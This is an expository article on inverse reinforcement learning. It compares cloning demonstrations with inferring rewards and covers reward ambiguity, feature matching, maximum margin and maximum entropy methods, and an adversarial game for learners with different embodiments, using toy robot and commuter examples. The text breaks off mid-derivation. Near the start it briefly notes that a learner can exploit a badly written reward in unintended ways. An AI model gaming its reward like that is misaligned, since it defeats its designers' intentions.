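# Inverse reinforcement learning: explaining demonstrations versus imitating them, adversarial games, and differences in embodiment

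## Demonstrations, policies and rewards: the basic terms

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods in machine learning and control theory that use recordings of an agent's behaviour to infer what the agent was trying to achieve. It belongs to imitation learning, the wider field in which one system (the *learner*) acquires a skill from examples that a person or another system (the *demonstrator*) provides. A designer can instead write the goal down as a formula, but this is often harder than it looks, and demonstrating the task can be easier. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer might award a point for every action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic, but would then have to keep adjusting the formula because it ignores the need for a safe gap to the cars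 in front and behind. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a learner can also exploit a badly written formula in ways its designer never wanted.

Imitation is harder when the learner cannot do what the demonstrator does. *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and Embodiment Transfer* (Chen, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a learner that must imitate a slower robot capable of walking over barriers. The learner is faster but cannot cross the barriers, so it cannot copy the demonstrator's movements exactly. It is not obvious whether a good imitation would stay as close as possible to the slower robot the whole way or just get to the same place.

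### States, actions and dynamics

We can define the terms with a toy version of the example, using made-up numbers. The robots are on a floor of square cells, with a barrier across the middle and a goal on the far side.

The *state* is everything about the present needed to predict what happens next. Gammelli and colleagues give a strict condition that, given the current state and future inputs, how the system reached that state makes no difference to what follows. For the toy robots, the state is just the cell a robot occupies. If their batteries could run flat, the state would also have to include the charge.

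An *action* is what the agent chooses at each time step, such as a move north, south, east or west. The *dynamics* are the probabilities, written τ(s′ | s, a) by Chen and colleagues, of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. On a slippery floor, "north" might move a robot one cell north with probability 0.8 and leave it in place with probability 0.2.

The two robots differ only in τ. When the demonstrator chooses "north" at the barrier, it climbs, but when the learner does the same, it stays put. Their difference in speed is also part of τ, since the learner moves two cells per time step and the demonstrator only one. An agent's *embodiment* is what it can do, expressed as its available actions and its dynamics.

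A *policy*, written π(a | s), is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state, and stochastic if it leaves something to chance. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from the start to the *horizon* T, the last time step that counts. From a given starting state, the probability of a trajectory is a product with two kinds of factor:

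P(trajectory) = π(a₁ | s₁) · τ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · τ(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

Half of the factors come from the policy and half from the dynamics. So even with the demonstrator's exact policy, the learner would not reproduce the demonstrator's trajectories. It would walk up to the barrier and push against it until time ran out.

### Rewards and features

A *reward* is a number attached to each state, or to each state and action, that measures how desirable it is. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this literature. Many versions add a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no end. Chen and colleagues don't need it because they fix a horizon and add up the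 rewards before it.

Reinforcement learning is the forward problem. Given a reward, find the policy with the highest expected total. To run the problem backwards one needs some restriction on what the reward can look like, and the common one is that it is a weighted sum of *features*, measurable properties of a state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … = w · φ(s)

Suppose the toy robots' reward depends on two features. The first, φ₁, is 1 in every state before the goal, so its total counts the time spent on the way. The second, φ₂, is 1 on top of the barrier. The demonstrator has two sensible routes. Going over the barrier takes 4 steps, one of them on the barrier, so the feature totals are (4, 1). Going round takes 8 steps and gives (8, 0). If the demonstrator climbs over in three recordings out of four, the average totals are (5, 0.75). These averages are the *feature expectations* of its behaviour.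 Any policy's expected reward is the weights multiplied by its feature expectations, w · μ(π). With a penalty of 1 per step and 2 per barrier crossing, the demonstrator's expected reward is −5 − 1.5 = −6.5.

Would those weights explain the recordings? Not quite. Under them the direct route scores −6 and the detour −8, so the one recording in four that goes round looks like a mistake. Raise the barrier penalty to 4 and both routes score −8, which makes every recording optimal. (Doubling both penalties works equally well, and so does setting them to zero, which is the notorious difficulty that many rewards fit the same behaviour.)

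### Two ways to use a demonstration

*Behavioural cloning* uses supervised learning to fit a policy directly to the demonstrated state-action pairs, without modelling the demonstrator's purpose. For a stochastic policy, this means maximising the probability of the demonstrated actions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes this equivalently as minimising their negative log-likelihood.

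The usual early reference for cloning is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct steering direction, and said he hoped to train it on a human driver next. That version drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau cloned a human driver in a follow-up, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove for about five minutes at roughly four miles an hour while the network learned to match each camera image with the person's steering direction at that moment. It could then drive parts of the road that were not in its training data, at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. This required altering the data, because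 a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back there, and a network's small errors will eventually take it off centre. Pomerleau therefore shifted every image sideways in software, seven times to each side, and corrected the steering direction to match.

The demonstrator need not be human. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of control engineering, describes neural networks that learn to copy model predictive control, a method that solves a new optimisation problem at every time step. The network often runs much faster than the controller it copies.

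*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same kind of recordings to infer a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is good. The learner can then compute a policy for that reward using its own dynamics.

The idea of inverse reinforcement learning is older than the term. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed what he called the inverse problem of optimal control theory: given a control law, find all the performance indices for which it is optimal. A control law is a policy, and a performance index is a total reward, up to a change of sign. Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. His main result is a test of how the feedback behaves at each frequency, and some stable control laws fail it. So a given class of rewards may contain none that explains a particular behaviour.

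Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, moved the question to Markov decision processes. They characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal, then gave three algorithms for picking one, the last of which needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories. The terminology has remained a little inconsistent since. Gammelli and colleagues treat "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning" as synonyms, whereas Arora and Doshi reserve "inverse optimal control" for methods that output a mapping from states to actions. Chen and colleagues use "inverse optimal control" in their title and say that all these methods *rationalise* demonstrations, meaning that they explain them as the pursuit of some reward.

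A cloned policy walks the fast robot into the barrier, whereas a reward that penalises time and climbing sends it round the end. At two cells per step, the eight-cell detour takes 4 steps, so the robot reaches the goal at the same moment as a demonstrator that climbs straight over. For most of the journey, however, the two robots are far apart. This is fine if the aim was only to reach the goal, but it is a poor imitation if the fast robot was meant to walk alongside the slower one and carry its tools. The reward does not measure this separation, so one also needs an *imitative loss*, a number for how bad it is that the learner is in one state while the demonstrator is in another.

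### Zero-sum games

One problem with an imitative loss is that the learner has to act in situations where it has no recording of what the demonstrator would do. Chen and colleagues handle this with game theory, and the part they need can be shown in a table with four entries.

Suppose both robots come to a wall too high for either to cross. The demonstrator will go around the west or east end, and the learner must choose an end before it knows which one the demonstrator will take. The entries are the learner's losses. Wrongly choosing west brings a larger loss than wrongly choosing east because the way back is longer.

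| | Demonstrator goes west | Demonstrator goes east |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner goes west** | 0 | 4 |
| **Learner goes east** | 2 | 0 |

If an *adversary* chooses the column and gains exactly what the learner loses, the game is *zero-sum*. The player who moves second has the advantage. If the learner always goes west, the adversary replies with east and the learner loses 4. If the learner always goes east, the adversary replies with west and the learner loses 2. The learner can therefore limit its loss to 2 when it has to commit to one row. When the adversary has to commit to one column instead, it can't guarantee itself any gain, because the learner will pick the row with zero loss.

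Randomising removes it. A *mixed strategy* is a set of probabilities over the available choices. If the learner goes west with probability 1/3, its expected loss is 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 when the demonstrator goes west and 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 when the demonstrator goes east, so the adversary cannot increase the loss by favouring either direction. If the adversary chooses west with probability 2/3, the learner's expected loss is also 4/3 whichever row it picks. These two strategies form an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone.

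That the two guarantees meet at the same number is no accident of these four entries. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they always meet in a zero-sum game with finitely many choices on each side. With p for the learner's mixed strategy and q for the adversary's, his *minimax theorem* is

min over p of (max over q of expected loss) = max over q of (min over p of expected loss)

Once both players can randomise, it no longer matters which has to reveal its strategy first. The number on both sides is the value of the game, which is 4/3 here.

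The adversary represents what the learner does not know, rather than a real demonstrator, who would rarely try to make the learner fail. Demonstrations limit the loss the adversary can cause. Suppose the recordings show the demonstrator going west nine times in ten, and the adversary must match that frequency. The learner should then always go west, for an expected loss of 0.4. Its cautious mixture would still have an expected loss of 4/3.

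### What Chen and colleagues proposed

The 2016 proposal is this game on a larger scale. Each row and column becomes a complete policy, the adversary may pick any policy that agrees with the demonstrations on certain measured features, and the learner picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. Chen and colleagues defend this pessimism by arguing that an unwarranted guess about the demonstrator can do real harm when the loss is unusual or the learner's body is different. Earlier methods had a particular loss built in. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, minimises the log loss, which scores how much probability a model gave to what the demonstrator actually did. In the game the loss is an input, so whoever sets the task can supply the distance between two robots, or any other measure that adds up over time steps. Earlier work also typically assumed that demonstrator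 and learner have the same actions and dynamics, in which case the learner's main task is to predict the demonstrator well. Chen and colleagues give each player its own dynamics, but require both sets to be known in advance.

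## Explaining demonstrations with a reward, and how that differs from copying them

Engineers close a motorway bridge for repairs. On ten recorded mornings, a commuter leaves the motorway at the last exit before the bridge and drives through a town instead, and the journey takes 35 minutes. Then the bridge reopens, and the direct route takes 20 minutes.

A policy cloned from the ten recordings still takes the exit when the bridge is open, since that is the only action the commuter chose there. Adding the bridge's condition to the state doesn't help much, because none of the recordings show an open bridge. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) tested a simple baseline of this sort, which repeats the expert's action wherever it has seen the expert act and picks at random everywhere else. A learner that explains the detour as an attempt to save time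 assigns a reward of −1 to each minute, plans again with the bridge open, and stays on the motorway.

The explaining learner has done three separate things. It has *inferred a reward* of −1 per minute. It has used that reward to *predict the demonstrator*, concluding that the commuter will now cross the bridge. It has also *chosen its own action*, which followed directly from the prediction only because learner and commuter drive the same kind of car. Suppose the learner is a lorry too heavy for the bridge. The inferred reward and the prediction stay the same, but the lorry should take the exit, as the clone did, though for a different reason. If the lorry also has to stay within radio range of the commuter, its best route might be a road along the near bank that neither vehicle has used.

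How good an explanation has to be depends on what it is for. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that preferences inferred only for imitation don't need to match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as they help with imitation. They do need to match if the goal is to understand the demonstrator.

"Imitating" can mean cloning the demonstrator's actions, or minimising a stated loss between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's inferred behaviour. Chen and colleagues use the second sense. They compare the learner with how the demonstrator would behave in the new situation, which nobody has recorded. This also differs from following a recorded path. Abbeel and Ng mention a robot arm from 1997 whose reward penalised the squared distance from a demonstrated trajectory. That works when the trajectory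 is itself the task, but motorway traffic is different every time, so the trajectory from one drive is a poor guide to the next.

### Why demonstrations don't determine a reward

The ten mornings have other explanations. Perhaps the commuter likes a bakery in the town, or is afraid of bridges. In either case, the commuter would drive through the town while the bridge was shut and keep doing so after it reopened. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, as it did for the robots. More recordings from the same weeks would not show which explanation is right. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, stress that the ambiguity remains even if one knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. Researchers call the problem *ill-posed* because of this ambiguity.

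One response is to keep all the candidates. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal:

feasible set = { r : J(π_E, r) = max over π of J(π, r) }

Here π_E is the demonstrator's policy and J is the expected total reward under the demonstrator's dynamics. Ng and Russell described such a set in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Metelli and colleagues studied it in its own right in 2021.

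The example of the two robots and the barrier shows how the set changes with the demonstrations. Let c be the cost of a time step and b the cost of crossing the barrier. Climbing over costs 4c + b and going round costs 8c. If the demonstrator always climbs, b can be anything up to 4c. The earlier recordings, three climbs and one detour, need b to equal 4c exactly. c can't be negative, because the robot would then do best by standing still. Now suppose the robot stumbles on its way round and takes 9 steps rather than 8. This route is only optimal if 9c = 8c, so the only reward left is the one where both costs are zero. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that with noisy demonstrations, degenerate rewards may be the only ones left.

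To allow for mistakes, Lazzati and colleagues also define a looser feasible set, containing the rewards under which the demonstrator's expected reward falls short of the optimum by an amount between L and U. They propose grading rewards by the size of this shortfall. With c = 1 and b = 4, the stumble raises the average cost from the optimal 8 to 8.25, a shortfall of 0.25. The zero reward has no shortfall, so grading alone can't rule it out. Setting L above zero does, but requires knowing that the demonstrator makes mistakes and roughly how much expected reward those mistakes lose.

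Even among rewards that aren't empty, some differences never show up in behaviour. The best-known is *potential shaping*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The additions cancel over a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Since the agent can't change where it starts, every policy's total shifts by the same amount. (With a fixed horizon, Φ also has to be equal in all final states.) For example, without discounting, one could give the commuter 5 points for entering the town and take away 5 for leaving it. The new reward seems to describe someone who likes arriving and dislikes leaving, but the best route is the same as before. Andrew Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping preserves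 the optimal policies under any dynamics.

How much more remains undetermined depends on how we assume the demonstrator chooses. Skalse and Abate work this out for the usual assumptions. If the demonstrator is optimal, its policy reveals which actions are best but, except in trivial environments, not how all other policies rank. If it acts with a particular kind of randomness that makes worse mistakes rarer, its policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the expected amount. Neither change affects the ranking of policies under the original dynamics. A demonstrator who errs in a known way therefore tells us more about the reward than one who never errs. But real people don't follow these formulas, so we don't know exactly how they err.

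### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng get round the ambiguity by showing that the learner can do without the right reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1. With μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, every such w satisfies

|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

The goal is therefore to find a policy whose feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the demonstrator's. Its expected reward is then also within ε of the demonstrator's, whatever reward the demonstrator was trying to maximize.

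The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. It stops when that margin is ε or less. The learner can then mix the listed policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it throughout.

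The sufficient number of demonstrations grows with the number of features k, not with the number of states. The bound is 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For ten features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and a 5% chance of failure, this is about 12,000 trajectories. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice.

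None of this uses an imitative loss. If a single flawless demonstration is the best policy for some reward weights, the learner can reproduce it using any weights that make it the only best policy. Noisy demonstrations are harder because there may be no single policy whose averages match theirs, in which case the learner has to mix several policies. Chen and colleagues object that many different mixtures match, and that switching between extreme policies often imitates the demonstrations badly.

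The stumbling robot shows how badly matching averages can fail to reproduce the demonstrations. Its four recordings average 5.25 steps and 0.75 barrier crossings. If the horizon is 20 steps, a learner could match both averages exactly by climbing in 75% of runs, going round without a stumble in about 23%, and standing still until time runs out in the remaining 2%. Those occasional 20-step idle runs raise the average by as much as the one step the demonstrator wasted in a single run.

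Paul Christiano, in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, argues that the method is direct imitation despite its rewards, since it copies every quirk that linear features can measure and never outperforms the expert. He is right about the mixture, but individual policies on the list can outperform the demonstrator, and Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could inspect them and pick one. Christiano also raises the case of a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot. The weights that best distinguish the two may then reward star-collecting above all, and a learner that chases stars it can't get may score few points even if it could have matched the human's score by other means.

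### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, set out to mimic behaviour and took no position on whether a real reward lay behind it. They look for a reward under which the demonstration beats every alternative, and beats the very different alternatives by more. For one demonstration, leaving out some scaling constants, the problem is

minimise ½‖w‖² + Cζ, subject to w · μ_E + ζ ≥ w · μ(π) + L(π) for every policy π

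L(π) is the imitative loss of behaving like π instead of like the demonstrator. The *slack* ζ is the amount by which the demonstration misses its required margin, and C sets the price of missing it. At the optimum the slack equals

max over π of [w · μ(π) + L(π)] − w · μ_E

which is the *structured hinge loss*. It is zero once the demonstration wins by enough, and it grows in proportion to the shortfall. The zero reward no longer gets through for free, because it leaves all policies tied and so misses every margin.

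The method accepts any loss that is a sum over states and actions. Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the states that the planner visits and the teacher did not. They got somewhat better results when they smoothed this count so that paths near the teacher's had a smaller loss.

For the robots, suppose that taking the wrong route has a loss of 6 and that the demonstrator always climbs. Going round must cost at least 6 more than climbing, so 4c − b ≥ 6. The smallest weights that satisfy this are c ≈ 1.41 and b ≈ −0.35. The negative b means that crossing a barrier is rewarded. The recordings contain no evidence for such a reward, which appears only because the method chooses the shortest weight vector that satisfies the constraint. A designer who finds it absurd can forbid negative costs, an option Ratliff and colleagues allow for, and get c = 1.5 and b = 0.

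With three climbs and one detour, no weights can satisfy every recording's constraint, since each route would have to beat the other by 6. The total shortfall is smallest when climbing beats the detour by 6, which leaves a shortfall of 12 on the detour recording. The learner then always climbs. With two recordings of each route, the total shortfall is 24 for any weights that keep the routes within 6 of each other. The method breaks the tie by choosing the smallest weights, which are zero. Slack therefore works well when the demonstrator makes an occasional mistake, but poorly when the demonstrator really does behave in two ways. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) make a similar criticism in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and add that the same problem arises when the demonstrator behaves well but the planner's model omits something the demonstrator responded to. Chen and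 colleagues also note that the method is not Fisher consistent, so even with unlimited data it may not find the policy with the smallest loss.

Ratliff and colleagues provide some of the more direct evidence that explaining demonstrations can work better than copying them. They trained their method on a satellite image with one example path drawn on it, then used the learned costs to plan a route in a separate region of the map. The planned route followed roads when the example had kept to the road, and stayed among trees when the example had done that instead. On a second map, built from laser readings, they compared the method with a classifier trained to copy the teacher's next step. The classifier usually predicted between 70% and 85% of individual steps correctly, but the paths it produced matched the teacher's poorly. If errors were independent, a classifier that is right 85% of the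 time would get ten steps in a row right only about 20% of the time. Ratliff and colleagues say they found it hard to design good features for the classifier, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues start from the same matching condition as Abbeel and Ng, and then ask which of the many matching behaviours to choose. Their answer is the one with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Any other choice would favour some paths for reasons that the features don't supply. When actions have certain outcomes, the result is

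P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) is the path's feature totals and Z, the *normaliser*, is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths. Equally good paths are equally likely, and a path's probability falls exponentially as its cost rises.

These weights maximise the probability of the demonstrations, so the method minimises the log loss. It repeatedly compares the feature totals in the demonstrations with the model's expected totals, and adjusts the weights until the two agree.

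When outcomes depend on chance, the 2008 method multiplies the formula by the probabilities from the dynamics, which Ziebart and colleagues justified as an approximation. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) gave the method a cleaner basis by proving that it picks the distribution closest to the dynamics among all those that match the features. The paper also showed that the published algorithms computed only approximate gradients, and that exact ones improved the learned rewards. But suppose a road is clear on half of all days, and a jam lowers the reward by 2. Among trips on that road, the formula gives the clear ones a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, rather than 50%, as though drivers could influence the traffic.

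Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's *maximum causal entropy* of 2010 leaves the dynamics alone and randomises only the actions, each of which can depend on what has happened so far but not on what chance will bring next. In Skalse and Abate's notation, the demonstrator maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + α H(π(s_t)) ) ]

where H is the entropy of the action choice and α sets how much randomness is worth. The 2008 and 2010 versions agree when actions have certain outcomes.

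This method assumes that demonstrations are noisy. If the robots have only their two routes, the odds of climbing are exp(4c − b) to 1. To match three climbs in four recordings, 4c − b must equal ln 3, about 1.1. With c = 1, the barrier's penalty, b, is about 2.9, which makes climbing somewhat better than going round but still gives going round a probability of one in four. The log loss rules out a policy that always climbs, because that policy gives the fourth recording a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite.

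Ziebart and colleagues tested the 2008 version on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data and a road map with more than 300,000 segments. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of 7,403 other trips from their starting points and destinations.

| Method | Average share of route distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
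|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected speed | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement is statistically significant, though simply predicting the fastest route achieves most of the same accuracy. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), by the same four researchers, used inferred preferences to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination itself from a partly driven route. All of these tests measured prediction. None tested whether the inferred preferences were the drivers' real reasons, or required a learner with a different vehicle to act on them.

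### How an unused loop can change the explanation

The normaliser sums over every possible path, including ones that no sensible driver would take. Chen and colleagues show what can go wrong with a tiny road map. From the start, the driver comes to a junction. One road leads to the destination, and two side streets with identical features lead back to the junction. Let C₀ be the cost of the direct path and C₁ the cost of each trip round a side street. A path with i loops costs C₀ + iC₁, and there are 2ⁱ such paths, because the driver picks one of two streets each time. So

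Z = e^(−C₀) × Σ 2ⁱ exp(−iC₁), summed over i = 0, 1, 2, …

Each term is 2e^(−C₁) times the one before. The sum is finite only if that factor is below 1, so C₁ must exceed ln 2, about 0.693. At C₁ = 0.6 the factor is 1.098, and the sum diverges because each extra loop doubles the number of paths but reduces the likelihood of each by less than half. The restriction on C₁ applies even if no demonstration enters a side street.

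Even a cost above the threshold can give poor predictions. The direct path has probability 1 − 2e^(−C₁), which is only 26% when C₁ = 1. If one of the identical side streets is removed, the threshold drops to zero and the probability becomes 1 − e^(−C₁), or 63% at the same cost. With both streets present, C₁ has to reach about 5.3 before the direct path has a probability of 99%. If the side streets share features with roads the demonstrator uses, the costs of those roads rise too. Chen and colleagues call a method *cycle sensitive* when map details unrelated to the demonstrations can constrain the inferred costs in this way.

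Ziebart and colleagues knew that the sum could diverge, but they point out that it always converges with a finite horizon or with discounting. They also point out that if the demonstrations all reach their destination in finitely many steps, the best-fitting weights must give a finite sum. The method therefore doesn't break down as the formula alone suggests, but a finite sum can still give a bad model. With C₁ = 0.6 and at most 20 loops, the direct path has a probability of about 1.6%. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues largely avoided the issue by discarding trips that were too cyclic and comparing each demonstrated route only with a limited class of reasonably good ones.

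### When prediction is enough

If the learner and demonstrator have the same embodiment and the loss is the log loss, predicting and imitating are the same task. Suppose that when the bridge is open, the commuter crosses it on 60% of mornings and goes through the town on 40%. The policy with the smallest expected log loss crosses with probability 0.6, which is also the best prediction of how likely the commuter is to cross.

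With a different loss, predicting the commuter well no longer means copying them. If the learner incurs a loss of 1 whenever it takes a different route from the commuter, copying the 60–40 split gives an average loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while always crossing gives 0.4. The learner still needs the prediction, but its best policy differs from the commuter's. So even between agents with the same abilities, good prediction suffices only in a limited sense, because the learner must still optimise the loss.

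Explanation can also drop out of the picture. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from the fact that a cloned policy already contains a reward that fits the maximum entropy model, namely

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

The exponentials of these rewards are the cloned probabilities, which sum to 1 in every state. With α = 1, every state therefore has a value of log 1 = 0 once the bonus for randomness is included. Since no state is worth more than another, the best policy is the clone itself. The paper proves that this reward gives the same differences in value between policies as any other reward that fits, if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. But the calculation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so when the bridge reopens, the best policy for this reward is still to take the exit.

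Even a perfect prediction of the commuter's route isn't enough for the lorry. The lorry can never cross the bridge, so it can't match the commuter by crossing on 60% of mornings. It has to choose among the routes it can drive, based on where the commuter is likely to be. A wrong prediction can then do more harm than it would to another car, because a small error about the commuter's route may put the lorry on the wrong side of the river.

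## The game between a learner and an adversary who stands in for the demonstrator

The recordings of the commuter's past mornings are consistent with several predictions about tomorrow, which can place the commuter on opposite banks of the river. A lorry that plans for only one prediction does well if that prediction is right. Chen and colleagues instead have the learner prepare for whichever prediction consistent with the recordings would be worst for it.

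### The objective

The learner looks for the policy that achieves

min over π̂ of max over π̌ in Ξ of E[ Σ loss(Ŝₜ, Šₜ) ]

where the sum runs over the time steps from 1 to T and E is the expected value. The hat marks whatever belongs to the learner, and the upside-down hat whatever belongs to the adversary, who stands in for the demonstrator. Ŝₜ and Šₜ are the states the two of them occupy at time t. Ξ is the *constraint set*, the policies that the adversary may use. For each policy the learner might adopt, the adversary finds the permitted reply that causes the largest total loss. The learner then adopts the policy for which this worst total is smallest.

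The loss compares the two players at the same moment, so it can penalize the fast robot's detour even if the robot reaches the goal on time. A designer who only cares about the arrival can include the time in the state and set the loss to zero before the last step. Chen and colleagues similarly handle losses that depend on actions by including the agent's earlier actions in the state.

Each player moves under its own dynamics, τ for the adversary and τ̂ for the learner. This keeps the worst case physically possible, because the adversary can climb the barrier but can't move faster than the real demonstrator or pass through walls.

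The two trajectories are independent. The probability of a pair of trajectories is a plain product:

P(both trajectories) = [π̌ · τ] × [π̂ · τ̂]

Neither player's moves affect the other's. The adversary knows the learner's policy, including its probabilities, but not how the learner's random choices will turn out, which is why randomising can protect the learner. Because the players move independently, the game can't represent a robot that watches its companion and adjusts its pace, or two robots that might block each other in a corridor. It also can't represent shared luck, such as a wet floor that slows both robots on the same day.

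The constraint set ties the adversary to the evidence. Chen and colleagues allow any convex set of constraints, and their main example is the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng:

π̌ is in Ξ if E[ Σ φ(Šₜ) ] = c̃

Here c̃ stands for the average feature totals in the demonstrations. "Convex" means that if two policies are in the set, so is the policy of tossing a coin at the start to choose which one to follow. The set of policies that match c̃ is convex, since a mixture of two policies with the right averages also has the right averages.

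The recordings don't constrain the adversary in any other way. In the barrier example, it can include the occasional idle runs if they increase the learner's loss. To forbid them, the designer has to measure another feature.

An exact match can also be impossible. On a floor where "north" works 80% of the time, moving one cell takes about 1.25 steps on average, but five lucky recordings may average exactly 1. No policy has an expected value of 1, so the constraint set is empty. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (Fathony, Asif and colleagues, 2018) uses the same game for classifiers and allows an approximate match.

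### Where the pessimism comes from

The game began as a problem about codes. In *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques*, Topsøe (1979) imagined an observer who reports the state of a physical system and wants the messages to be short on average. A good code gives common states short codewords, but the observer doesn't know how common each state is. "Nature" chooses the probabilities least favourable to the observer, among those consistent with what the observer knows about the system. Topsøe proved that, if the permitted distributions form a convex set with bounded entropy, the value of this game is the highest entropy among them. The observer's best code is the one suited to the distribution with that entropy (or, if the set doesn't contain one, to the limit that its distributions approach as their entropy rises towards that value).

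The ideal codeword for a state with probability q has length −log q, which is the log loss. The maximum entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case log loss, which gives a justification for maximum entropy besides the one Ziebart and colleagues gave for their choice of paths. The proof is short when the features have prescribed averages. The maximum entropy forecast has the form exp(α₀ + α · φ), so its log loss is −α₀ − α · φ. This loss depends on the outcome only through the features, whose averages nature can't change, so the forecaster's expected loss is the same whatever nature does.

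Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, considered problems where the log loss is the wrong loss. They generalized entropy to the smallest expected loss achievable by someone who knows the distribution. For the log loss, this is ordinary entropy. For the *0–1 loss*, which is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one, it is one minus the largest probability. For the squared distance between guess and outcome, it is the variance. Under broad conditions, nature's best strategy is the permitted distribution that maximizes this quantity, and the decision maker can guarantee an expected loss no greater than that maximum. Each loss therefore has its own version of the maximum entropy method, and the ordinary version is the one for the log loss.

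*Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Asif, Xing and colleagues, 2015) applied the adversarial approach to classifiers for which some mistakes are worse than others. In the slides *Pessimism is Great for Machine Learning!*, Brian Ziebart (2017), who also worked on the 2016 method, gives the example of a classifier that loses 1 for confusing a dog with a cat, but 5 for confusing either with a car. Finding the classifier with the smallest such loss on the training data is generally intractable, so the usual practice is to minimise a more convenient approximation, such as the structured hinge loss in maximum margin planning. Ziebart describes the adversarial approach as minimising the exact loss on approximate data instead. The data are approximate because the adversary can replace the training labels with any others that have the same averages.

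Chen and colleagues extended this from labels to policies. Their main addition is to let the two players choose from different options.

### Three positions on a track

A small example shows how much the game depends on the loss and the learner's body. A track has three positions, 0, 1 and 2, and the game lasts one time step. Position is the only feature, and the demonstrator's mean recorded position is 1.

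To keep its mean at 1, the adversary must stand at the two ends equally often. Let e be the probability of each end, where e can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The middle then has probability 1 − 2e. A demonstrator who always stood in the middle (e = 0) and one who alternated between the ends (e = 1/2) would have the same mean.

Start with the 0–1 loss, where the learner loses 1 unless it stands exactly where the adversary does. If the learner takes the middle with probability m, the expected loss is

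1 − m(1 − 2e) − (1 − m)e = 1 − m − e(1 − 3m)

The learner does best at m = 1/3, where the term with e vanishes and the loss is 2/3 whatever the adversary does. If m is smaller, the adversary always chooses the middle and the learner loses 1 − m. If m is larger, the adversary chooses only the ends and the learner loses (1 + m)/2. Both losses are more than 2/3. The learner can divide its remaining probability between the two ends in any way. The adversary's equilibrium strategy is to choose each position a third of the time.

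Grünwald and Dawid analyse the same game, with the positions labelled −1, 0 and 1, and point out that the learner needs a reply that does well against the worst-case demonstrator and is also safe if the adversary changes its behaviour. Against an adversary who uses each position equally often, every choice by the learner has an expected loss of 2/3, so always standing in the middle does as well as any other choice. But if the learner commits to the middle, the adversary can move to the ends and the loss is 1.

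Now let the loss be the squared distance between the two players. The expected loss separates into two parts:

E[(Ŝ − 1)²] + 2e

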